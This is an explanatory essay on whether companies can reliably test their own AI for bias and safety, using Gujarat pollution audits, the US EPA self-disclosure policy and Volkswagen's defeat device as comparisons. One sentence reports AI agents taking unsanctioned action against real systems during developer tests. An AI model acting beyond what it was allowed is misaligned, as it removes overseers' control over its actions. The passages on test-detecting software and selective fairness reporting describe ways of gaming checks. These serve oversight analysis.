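# Can regulated companies reliably test their own AI systems for discrimination and safety failures?

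## What it means for a company to test its own AI

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence mostly require the company that builds or uses a system (the regulated party) to meet a standard, and leave that company to test whether the system does. For example, an insurer checks its own pricing model for racial discrimination, and a chatbot's developer checks whether the model would help someone build a weapon. A test that the responsible company designs and runs is a self-test, and the company's own account of the result, to a regulator or the public, is a self-report. How far to believe self-reports matters in practice because regulators, customers and rejected job applicants often have little other evidence.

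Self-assessment is common in government provisions on AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, the UK and Japan but not the United States or China. It identifies 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because they offer a choice. Only six of the 136 are in binding law, so the count reflects what governments write down more than what companies must do.

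### Why governments leave the testing to companies

The main reason to have a company test its own AI is that it has the training data, the model and the engineers who know how the two fit together. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, add that AI systems vary so much, and change so quickly, that regulators could not write one test for all of them. They favour management-based regulation, which requires each firm to look for its own risks, plan against them and document what it did. Regulators or auditors may then inspect the plan. Fixed rules can backfire. If a rule bans race as an input, for example, a model can still pick it up from zip codes, and the ban may keep the developer from noticing. They also cite research on management-based rules in other fields, which found less foodborne illness after food-safety planning rules and less toxic air pollution in states with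 prevention-planning laws.

The other reason companies test their own AI is a shortage of competent outsiders. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Recital 125*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, says that systems this complex call for a procedure involving outside assessors. It limits that procedure, at least at first, because professional certifiers are experienced in product safety and these systems pose different kinds of risk. Outside regulated products, providers therefore assess their own systems, except in biometrics. These duties have not yet started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

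The same regulation lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias, on condition that no other party receives or accesses the data. This condition protects the people in the records, but on its face it also stops an outside auditor from rerunning the bias test on the same data.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) think most governments would struggle to do the testing themselves, because they would have difficulty hiring and keeping enough specialists and keeping pace with new models. They argue for private auditors, and several of them work for organisations that assess AI models. Regulators also sometimes do not know what there is to test. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says that regulators cannot demand facts about a system a company uses only in-house until they establish that the law covers it,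 but they need those facts to establish that it does.

### Discrimination tests and safety evaluations

Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face harms one protected group more than another. A lender's model can turn down Black applicants far more often than white ones even if race is not among its inputs. To test for this, a tester needs the model's decisions and each person's group, and compares outcomes across groups, often using an impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group). A tester who finds a gap also needs to know whether a different model might do the same job with a smaller one. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports a common view among scholars and regulators that firms are well placed to search for such a model because they oversee the training, and notes that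 the gap can sometimes be narrowed without reducing accuracy.

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could do something dangerous if someone asked, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, or is inclined to do something dangerous, such as deceiving its user. The first kind is a test of capability and the second a test of propensity. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, run many of these tests before release.

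The two kinds of test fail in different ways. A discrimination test compares outcomes across groups, usually over many ordinary decisions, so a tester who has the records has plenty of evidence. A safety evaluation often looks for behaviour that is rare or has not happened yet. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000. A tester who samples 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is 0.905), yet at a million conversations a day the model would do it about a hundred times daily. Testers can try to provoke dangerous behaviour with hostile prompts, which is called red-teaming, but the result then depends on their skill. Companies also keep adjusting the model and the software around it after a test, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

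### Who chooses, who pays and who checks

There are four basic ways to arrange a test.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-test | The company, from its own staff | The company | Often nobody, unless the regulator asks for the records |
| Company-paid audit | The company | The company | The outside firm checks the company; the regulator may or may not check the firm |
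| Auditor assigned by a regulator | The regulator | A common fund or a set fee, so that the auditor does not depend on the company's favour | The regulator, which can have some measurements repeated |
| Test by the regulator | The regulator, from its own staff | The public, or the industry through a levy | The company can contest the result, in court if need be |

The term "third-party audit" is used inconsistently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves "third-party auditor" for someone the company did not hire. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) follows an older convention, in which a third-party audit is done by an ostensibly independent party hired for the purpose, and adds that some writers use "external" and "third party" interchangeably. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label "third-party audit" who chose and paid the auditor. This matters because, in an experiment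 on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors whom the factories chose and paid routinely reported false readings.

AI developers can influence outside assessments through access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on confidential information. The assessors depend on the developers' goodwill for access, and sometimes for funding.

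A test by a public body removes most of these levers, though the results may not lead to any change. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with its own staff, but it tests only models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot make a company change one. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on the results. Under the 2026 regulation, the European Commission will also carry out the pre-market assessment itself for systems that the AI Office supervises and that need a third-party check.

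### When a finding is reliable

No matter who ran a test, a reader can ask whether it measures the right thing, whether all the results were reported, and whether someone else would get the same results.

A company can test its AI system honestly and thoroughly and still miss a danger. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman who was crossing a dark road in Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not correctly identify her. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. Regulators often leave such choices to the company. Most of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues examined name a type of test but give no threshold, benchmark or condition for failing. A company can therefore set its own pass mark and still truthfully report that it ran the required test.

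Incomplete reporting can make a bad system look good even if every reported number is true. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways to do this. A company can test its system against many statistical definitions of fairness and publish only the ones it satisfies, or it can add or drop attributes until a given measure comes out well. Suppose an unfair system has a 10% chance of passing any one fairness measure. If the company tries ten measures and the results are independent, the chance that the system passes at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a reader who sees only the favorable result cannot correct for the ones left out.

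The direct way to learn whether someone else would get the same result is a back-check, in which an independent tester repeats the measurement. The second tester needs to know what the first one did and had access to. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) graded 20 evaluation reports on frontier models, by developers and by outside groups, from 0 to 2 on how fully they described the work. The reports averaged 1.25 on what was under test and 1.15 on the procedure, but 0.35 on the testers' access and resources and 0.15 on how the testers were chosen and paid. Agreement between two testers doesn't prove that the test was a good one, since repeating a daylight driving test would give the same reassuring result without checking driving at night.

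### Companies that cannot find a fault and companies that will not

A company may fail to report a fault in its own AI because it lacks the means to find it, or because it has reason not to look or not to disclose what it finds. Brundage and colleagues attribute the shortcomings of developers' internal evaluations to both problems, saying that developers do not fully understand the risks of what they build and that commercial pressure can push safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early.

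More companies are likely to become unable to test their own AI reliably. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that regulation assumes a firm can foresee and control the risks of its own business. A bank that buys an AI agent from a supplier may be unable to do either. The supplier may keep what it knows about the model's weaknesses confidential, or may not know of them. Some risks arise only when one company's model interacts with another company's software, and appear only once the bank starts using them together. Penalizing the bank for concealment would not help in these cases, because the bank doesn't know about the risks.

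*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that developers lack both good methods and sufficient incentives to test their models' social effects. It compared what developers of 186 models reported at release about bias, privacy, environmental cost and other social effects with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. On a scale of detail from 0 to 3, developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the method, because the team chose outside papers that tested for these effects but scored developers' documents whether or not they did. The scores also measure only detail, not whether the tests were sound. The trends over time are more informative. Privacy reporting has always been thin, and good methods for testing privacy are scarce. But reporting on environmental costs was common in earlier years and then declined,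 and inability cannot explain that decline. One developer told the team that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

Companies do sometimes find faults and act on them. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool after finding that it favoured men, a bias it had learned from the company's own hiring records, which were skewed towards men. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems during tests. A company with a motive to stay silent about faults may therefore still report them, but a clean report from such a company is weaker evidence than the same report from someone without that motive.

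### What a clean report is worth

A little probability theory shows how much weaker. Let *p* be the chance that a system has a fault, as judged before any test. Let *m* be the miss rate, the share of faulty systems that the test, or the report of it, presents as sound. Let *f* be the false alarm rate, the share of sound systems that the report presents as faulty. Clean reports come from two groups: faulty systems that slip through, which make up *pm* of all systems, and sound systems that pass, which make up (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). The chance of a fault after a clean report is the first group's share of the total:

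*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

In a hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 systems are faulty (*p* = 0.2) and the test has a false alarm rate of 5% (*f* = 0.05), so 760 of the 800 sound systems get a clean report. If the miss rate is 10%, 20 faulty systems also get one, and the chance that a system with a clean report is faulty falls from 20% to 20 in 780, or about 2.6%. If the miss rate is 70%, the chance is 140 in 900, or about 15.6%. At a miss rate of 95%, a clean report would be worthless, because faulty and sound systems would pass equally often.

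The false alarm rate matters much less. Raising it from 5% to 20% in the good test increases the chance that a system with a clean report is faulty only from 2.6% to 3.0%. The starting estimate matters more. A reader who thinks half of all such systems are faulty would still put that chance at 9.5% after a clean report from the good test, and at 42% after one from the bad test.

The miss rate reflects both a company's inability to find faults and its unwillingness to report them. If its test catches a share *d* of faults, and it reports a share *r* of those, the miss rate is *m* = 1 − *dr*. A company that catches 30% of faults and reports all of them has a miss rate of 70%, as does a company that catches 90% and reports a third of them. A clean report from either company is equally informative to a reader, but better test methods would substantially lower only the first company's miss rate.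 Even if the second company caught every fault, it would still pass off two thirds of its faulty systems as sound.

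## Pollution audits in Gujarat: what changed when auditors no longer depended on the audited firm

Back-checks can show how often a set of reports misses problems. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues used them to test pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half of the plants in the study. They then sent a second team to repeat the auditors' readings at plants in both groups.

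### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat decided that government inspections were failing and ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, sampled the wastewater and chimney gas, and sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

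The court had anticipated a conflict of interest and added safeguards. Audit teams needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify them every two years. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. A plant that filed no audit risked closure.

Audit prices suggest that these safeguards did little. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and plants that stayed under the old system reported paying 24,000 on average. Carrying out a real audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

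The regulator thought the audit reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers went to court to end the audit scheme, complaining that the regulator never used the reports. According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), the High Court ruled against them in 2010 and told the regulator to make sure the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office".

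### How the experiment worked

The experiment covered all 473 small and medium-sized plants that were subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About nine in ten were textile plants. By random draw, 233 plants went into the treatment group and 240 stayed under the old system as a control group. The treatment had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
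- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same spots. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

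To set the second-year pay, the researchers computed a score for each auditor. For each pollutant *p*, they took the gap between the two readings and divided it by the standard deviation of the back-check readings (a measure of how widely those readings vary):

Δ*ₚ* = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

To score each auditor, the researchers averaged the gaps between the auditor's readings and the back-checks separately for six water measures and three air measures, then took the mean of the two averages. A score of zero means that the auditor agreed with the back-checks on average, and a negative score means under-reporting. Because errors in opposite directions cancel out, the score penalises consistent bias more than carelessness. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least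 accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants. Nobody had told the auditors that this could happen, and the results did not affect their pay or reach the regulator.

### What the back-checks found

The clearest case is suspended particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in chimney gas, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while back-checks found 59% over it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% falling between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

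The back-checks did not cluster below the limit as the audit readings did. They would have if the clustering had an innocent cause, such as plants spending just enough on filters to comply or the government setting a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. The back-checks also included more very low readings than the audits did. Duflo and colleagues suggest that, even when a plant was clean, writing down a number just inside the limit was cheaper for an auditor than measuring.

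Across all pollutants, 29% of the control group's audit readings falsely showed compliance. The treatment reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The table shows what this implies for a regulator reading the reports. The first and third rows come from Duflo and colleagues' estimates, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | 44% | 38% |
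| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Readings falsely reported as compliant | 29% | 5% |
| Miss rate: share of over-limit readings reported as compliant | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reading reported as compliant was really over the limit | 34% | 8% |

A report of compliance lowered the chance that a reading was over the limit from 44% to only 34% under the old system, but from 38% to 8% under the reformed one. The miss rates are approximate because they assume that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. If any did, the true miss rates would be higher.

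The 29% figure could also be too high or too low for other reasons. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly that day and stop doing so before the unannounced back-check. This would make an honest auditor's report look false, though it would not explain why so many readings fell just under the limit. The researchers also chose the control plants for back-checking partly to cover auditors who worked in both groups, so the figure may not hold for every auditor in the state.

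The treatment did not end false reporting. For particulate matter, 39% of the treatment group's audit readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Each year, around 30% of plants in each group filed no audit, so the treatment could not improve their reports. Duflo and colleagues found signs that these included especially dirty plants in the control group.

### The same auditors reported differently

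A simple comparison of the two groups cannot show why reporting improved, because better auditors may have volunteered for the new scheme, which paid more. But 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups in the second year, because the random draw gave many firms only part of the work they could handle and they were free to sell the rest of their time to control plants. These 15 firms had the same certification and much the same skills in both groups. The main differences were who had chosen them, how they earned their fee and whether anyone would check their work.

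When Duflo and colleagues compared each of these audit firms only with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treatment plants than at control plants. The gap across all auditors was 15 points. Because the gap appears within the same firm, it can't be explained by treatment plants having better auditors, by some firms having higher incomes, or by firms becoming more careful everywhere because they knew researchers were studying them.

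The comparison within the same audit firms is weaker on the most direct measure of honesty, the gap between an auditor's reading and the back-check of the same pollutant at the same plant. Across all auditors, the treatment closed nearly 70% of that gap. Within the same audit firms, the estimate was somewhat smaller and, with only about 1,100 pairs of readings, not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). The 18-point result uses over 13,000 readings, but most of them have no back-check. Both results point in the same direction, and together they make a good case that incentives drove the change.

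### Which of the four changes mattered

Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would have failed alone. If the fee rises but nobody checks the auditor's work, the auditor can pocket the difference or pass it back to the client. With back-checks alone, auditors who want plants to hire them again would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. An auditor assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees still could not afford to take the readings.

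Under the old system, the detection share *d* and the reporting share *r* in the miss-rate formula were both low. The higher fee let auditors afford proper measurement, while random assignment and back-checks made honest reporting safer for their business.

Some evidence, though not from random assignment, suggests that individual parts of the reform had their own effects. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, after a year of decline. The timing suggests that accuracy pay had an effect. The back-checks may have had one too. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently back-checked reported more accurately at control plants, where no one had announced any checks. Duflo and colleagues infer that those auditors had started to think a check was possible anywhere.

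### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own pollution readings at both groups of plants. Treatment plants polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than control plants on average, and nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The result depends partly on a few control plants with extreme readings. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the difference, to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue against capping because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty.

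The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The worst polluters cut back, but mostly not far enough to comply. Accurate reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. Plants at less than one and a half times the limit faced a closure warning or a power cut in under 10% of cases, while plants at more than ten times the limit faced one in over 70%.

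The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and that the cleaner air and water were worth $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive.

### Why pollution is an easier case than AI

The experiment covered one state and mostly one industry, and pollution is unusually easy to back-check. The auditors and back-checkers used the same technology and standard procedures, so a large and consistent gap between their readings suggested that the auditor was the cause. Discrimination tests can be checked in a fairly similar way if the second tester can get the same records, but the EU's condition on sharing sensitive data may prevent that.

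Safety evaluations are harder because two honest teams with different skills can get different answers. Paying testers to match a back-check makes sense only if the back-check is more accurate, and for many dangerous behaviours nobody yet knows which measurement is. A regulator could still assign testers at random and pay them a set fee regardless of their results, since neither reform requires an agreed method of measurement. Without back-checks, though, it would have trouble telling whether the testers had done the work.

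### After the experiment

Duflo and colleagues measured the effects over two years and warned that they might fade, for instance if back-checkers began colluding with auditors. The regulator adopted much of the design. 3ie, a non-profit that funded the study, reports that a revised scheme of January 2015 provided for randomly assigned auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. It does not mention a bonus for accuracy. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, software has assigned the auditors since March 2015, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the assignments. Plants still pay for the audit, but at a fixed price.

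Neither account includes new back-check results. The closest thing to a follow-up is *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General. It covers the audit reports of 26 industrial units in Gujarat for 2017–18 and 2018–19. Only six of the reports calculated the total pollution emitted into the air, and five of those got it wrong because the auditors had not converted units of measurement. The regulator had not asked the auditors about the missing figures. Some readings also disagreed with the regulator's own inspections and with automatic monitors.

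These findings show that reports from auditors assigned by the regulator could still be incomplete and wrong, and that the regulator had let this pass. They do not show that auditors had gone back to false reporting. The chapter does not give the size or direction of the disagreements, and many of the units were power stations, refineries and other large facilities, unlike the textile plants in the experiment. The state government replied that the legal limits apply to concentrations, not total amounts, although it had since told auditors to calculate both.

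A lack of staff may be part of the reason. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, operating consents under the main pollution laws more than tripled, from 9,251 to 30,964, while the number of samples the regulator took grew by only a quarter. In February 2018 the state abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts.

Other governments in India have copied parts of the scheme. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) exempted a middle category of polluters from routine inspection if they submitted a yearly audit by an auditor the board picked at random. This keeps plants from choosing their auditors, but it also removes the routine inspections that could have shown whether the audits were accurate.

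National rules followed on 29 August 2025 (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). They require random assignment of auditors and bar auditors from having other financial ties to the plants they audit. The audits are to supplement government inspections, not replace them. But the rules also list audits undertaken "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, without explaining how that fits with random assignment. They leave fees to later guidelines, and Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that they do not mention the conflict of interest in how auditors are paid. Auditors still could not apply in May 2026, when the National Productivity Council, which the government had chosen in March to run the system, announced that application forms would be available soon.

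### Credit ratings and factory audits

It was predictable that independent auditors would do better than auditors whom the firm selects and pays, but not how much better, or that plants would clean up in response. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) questioned whether anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better. The blogger considered the old system a straw man, found it surprising that Gujarat had allowed it at all, and noted that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. But the old system was common. Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other market in which the audited party does not hire the auditor directly. In New York City, companies pay the bias auditors of hiring software under a similar arrangement.

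Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, are a well-known example because the borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies with somewhat similar comparisons to their own. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of loans that featured in the 2008 financial crisis. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these more accurately than its more business-minded ratings team, and the difference between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

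Neither study assigned raters at random, so other differences between the teams or agencies could explain some of the gap. But the pattern matches Gujarat's, even in a market where large, well-known firms have reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues think that a few big auditors have better reasons to be accurate than many small ones, but that recent American history shows reputation is not enough without oversight. American reforms mostly still let clients choose and pay the firms that assess them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under an oversight body, but Congress did not adopt mandatory rotation of auditors, although three former heads of the securities regulator testified for it. In 2008 New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to be paid upfront, which makes it harder for a client to withhold the fee over a bad rating but still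 lets the client choose the agency.

Companies that buy from factories abroad also rely on outside audits, often of working conditions. Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a summary of the Gujarat study for managers, applies the result to these audits and says that auditors were 80% more likely to give a falsely favorable report when the factory chose and paid them. This understates the effect. False reports were 80% *less* common under the reform, so they were about five times as common under the old system. The finding about who pays probably applies to supplier audits too, but the size of the effect may differ. Auditors of working conditions often depend on interviews and payroll records. A factory can coach its workers and falsify its records, and a second visit may produce the same coached answers.

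## Companies that report their own violations: US environmental law and Volkswagen

The Gujarat reform took the choice of tester away from the factories. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does nearly the opposite under its Audit Policy, which began in 1995. Companies check their own compliance with environmental law, and EPA offers lower fines to those that report the violations they find. Nearly 3,500 facilities did so between 1997 and 2003, and researchers have used their records to study why companies report their own violations and whether they improve afterwards. The 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal is a harder case, because the company built the violation into its cars and designed them to pass the official test.

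### How the Audit Policy works

The policy has nine conditions. In the version that EPA (2000) issued, most of them fit into a sequence of steps:

1. The company finds a violation through regular internal audits or a compliance system. A reading from a monitor that the law already requires does not count, and neither does a problem that a regulator would probably have found anyway.
2. It tells EPA in writing within 21 days.
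3. It corrects the violation, usually within 60 days, and takes steps to prevent another.
4. EPA reduces the penalty.

The company must also cooperate with EPA. It gets no credit if the violation repeats a recent one, breaches an earlier order or settlement, or causes serious harm or imminent danger.

A civil fine normally has two parts. One recovers the money the company saved by breaking the law, and the other, the "gravity-based" part, punishes the company based on how serious the violation was. EPA (2021) offers to waive all of the gravity-based part if a company meets all nine conditions. It can still collect the savings, so that a company doesn't gain an advantage by buying a filter three years later than a competitor that bought one on time. EPA also gives a loose assurance that it will not refer the case for criminal prosecution.

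EPA has also long committed not to routinely ask for companies' audit reports, a policy that FedCenter, a US government website on environmental compliance, dates to 1986. This is meant to keep companies from avoiding audits for fear of what they would reveal, and US law gives lenders' self-tests for discrimination a legal privilege for a similar reason. But EPA's policy also means that it sees the violations companies disclose without seeing what else their audits found, so it cannot work out what share of violations the audits catch, or what share of those the companies report.

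### When it pays to confess

Kaplow and Shavell (1991) made the economic case for rewarding confessions in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. If a violation carries a $100,000 fine and the regulator catches one violator in ten, a violator who stays silent pays $10,000 on average. If the regulator charges slightly less than $10,000 to anyone who confesses, violators do better by confessing, and breaking the law is still almost as expensive as before. The regulator saves the cost of finding violators who confess, and those violators avoid the risk of the full fine.

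The Audit Policy's incentives are less even. Let *B* be the money a company saved by breaking the law, *C* the cost of correcting the violation, *G* the gravity-based penalty and *q* the chance that a regulator catches the company. A company that confesses pays *B* + *C*. If it stays silent, it pays *B* + *C* + *G*, but only if a regulator catches it. Confessing is therefore cheaper when

*B* + *C* < *q*(*B* + *C* + *G*)

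The table applies this to two invented violations, with a 10% chance of getting caught.

| | A report the company never filed | A missing pollution filter |
|---|---|---|
| Savings plus cost of correction (*B* + *C*) | $1,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Gravity-based penalty (*G*) | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost of confessing | $1,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Average cost of staying silent | $2,100 | $170,000 |
| Chance of getting caught above which confessing is cheaper | 5% | 71% |

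The waiver gives a company a reason to disclose the unfiled report but not the missing filter, because most of the filter's cost is its purchase price, which the waiver does not cover. This reasoning leaves out reputation, criminal liability and many managers' wish to obey the law, but it fits what companies have disclosed. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations disclosed under the policy with those that EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor and more likely to concern reporting than emissions.

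Part of this difference comes from the policy, which gives no credit for disclosing violations that cause serious harm. The comparison cannot show whether companies overlooked their serious violations, fixed them quietly or hid them. But it means that a large number of disclosures is poor evidence that companies are disclosing their most serious violations.

Disclosures of minor violations can still be useful. An inspector who visits a plant may notice a missing filter, but is less likely to notice that the plant never reported a chemical it uses. Regulators also visit less often than they would like. In 1999 EPA reported that about half the states lacked the resources to carry out the inspections they had committed to. Some companies also disclosed serious violations, such as illegal shipments of hazardous waste and failures to install required pollution controls. Because the policy excludes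 violations that a regulator was likely to find anyway, many of the disclosed violations would probably have stayed hidden without it.

### What makes facilities disclose, and whether they improve

Jodi Short, a legal scholar, and Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School studied the policy in a series of papers. *Coerced Confessions* (2008), which used a data set they built from the programme's records, found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. The formula above would predict this if enforcement makes managers think that regulators are more likely to catch them. Another study, however, found no sign that inspections and enforcement actions increased use of the policy. It also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones.

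Disclosing a violation under the policy also commits a facility to keep auditing itself. Toffel and Short (2008), in the working paper *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether facilities kept that commitment. They assembled about 560,000 yearly records of US facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. They measured performance by one-off releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from spills and ruptured tanks. They reasoned that a facility that really audits itself will maintain its equipment and train its staff, and so have fewer accidents.

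On average, facilities had fewer of these releases after they disclosed violations, and regulators inspected them less. But the working paper found strong evidence of both effects only among facilities that already had clean records, not among those with a history of violations. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) report that disclosing facilities improved both their compliance and environmental performance, and conclude that the lighter scrutiny was justified. The abstract of that version does not limit these findings to facilities with clean records.

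EPA inspectors disagreed about what a self-reported violation suggests about a facility. One told the researchers that a disclosure would make her less suspicious. Another said it would make him more suspicious, because a facility that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them elsewhere.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties. Those with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

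In these papers, enforcement seems to lead facilities to report more of their own violations, but those that promise to reform under an explicit threat are less likely to follow through. If regulators reward self-reporting with fewer inspections, they weaken the surveillance that seems to make self-policing work. Inspecting a random sample of the facilities that report violations would preserve some of that pressure while saving effort.

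### How selection could mislead these studies

In Gujarat, factories were chosen at random for the new audits. Facilities decided whether to use the Audit Policy, so those that did may have differed from the rest from the start. A plant with a conscientious manager might both disclose a violation and have fewer spills, even if the audits themselves made no difference. Researchers can compare plants of similar size and with similar records, but they have no data on how conscientious the managers are.

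Timing could also mislead, because a facility that discloses after an unusually bad year will probably have a better record the next year whatever it does. Recorded violations are an especially risky measure because regulators inspected disclosing facilities less, and inspectors find fewer violations when they visit less often. Toffel and Short avoid this problem by using toxic releases, but facilities report those releases themselves. A plant could look dirtier after disclosing because it became more careful about its paperwork, or cleaner because it stopped reporting small spills.

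A study of 178 chemical facilities found that those that used the policy had much the same trend in toxic emissions afterwards as those that did not. Formal enforcement actions were the best predictor of reductions. Toffel and Short used a far larger sample and measured accidental releases rather than total emissions, so both results could be correct.

Selection matters less to a regulator who only wants to know where to send inspectors. If well-run facilities are the ones that report their own violations, a report helps identify them, whether or not self-auditing improved them. Toffel and Short argue that the signal is informative because a company has to pay for an audit system and draw attention to its own violation, which a bad performer might not risk. But this works only while disclosure is voluntary. If a law requires every AI developer to test its systems and report the results, filing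 a report no longer distinguishes careful companies from careless ones.

### How Volkswagen's cars passed the test

The Audit Policy covers violations that a company discovers, but Volkswagen already knew about its violation because it had installed the software that caused it in its own cars.

A carmaker needs an EPA certificate before it can sell a model in the United States. It runs most of the emissions tests itself, and EPA repeats some of them. In a laboratory, the car's driven wheels turn on rollers, called a chassis dynamometer, while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. A fixed schedule makes results from different cars and laboratories comparable, but Volkswagen's engineers therefore also knew in advance what the car's sensors would register during a test.

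EPA's notice of violation, dated 18 September 2015, describes how the software detected the official emissions test. It tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had run. During the test the car is on rollers, so the wheels spin for many minutes while nobody steers. When the readings matched the test, the software ran the emissions controls in full. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful air pollutants, at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Such software is called a defeat device, and the Clean Air Act prohibits it. Yacobucci (2015), writing for the research service of the US Congress, reported that nearly half a million cars were affected.

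### How outside researchers exposed the difference

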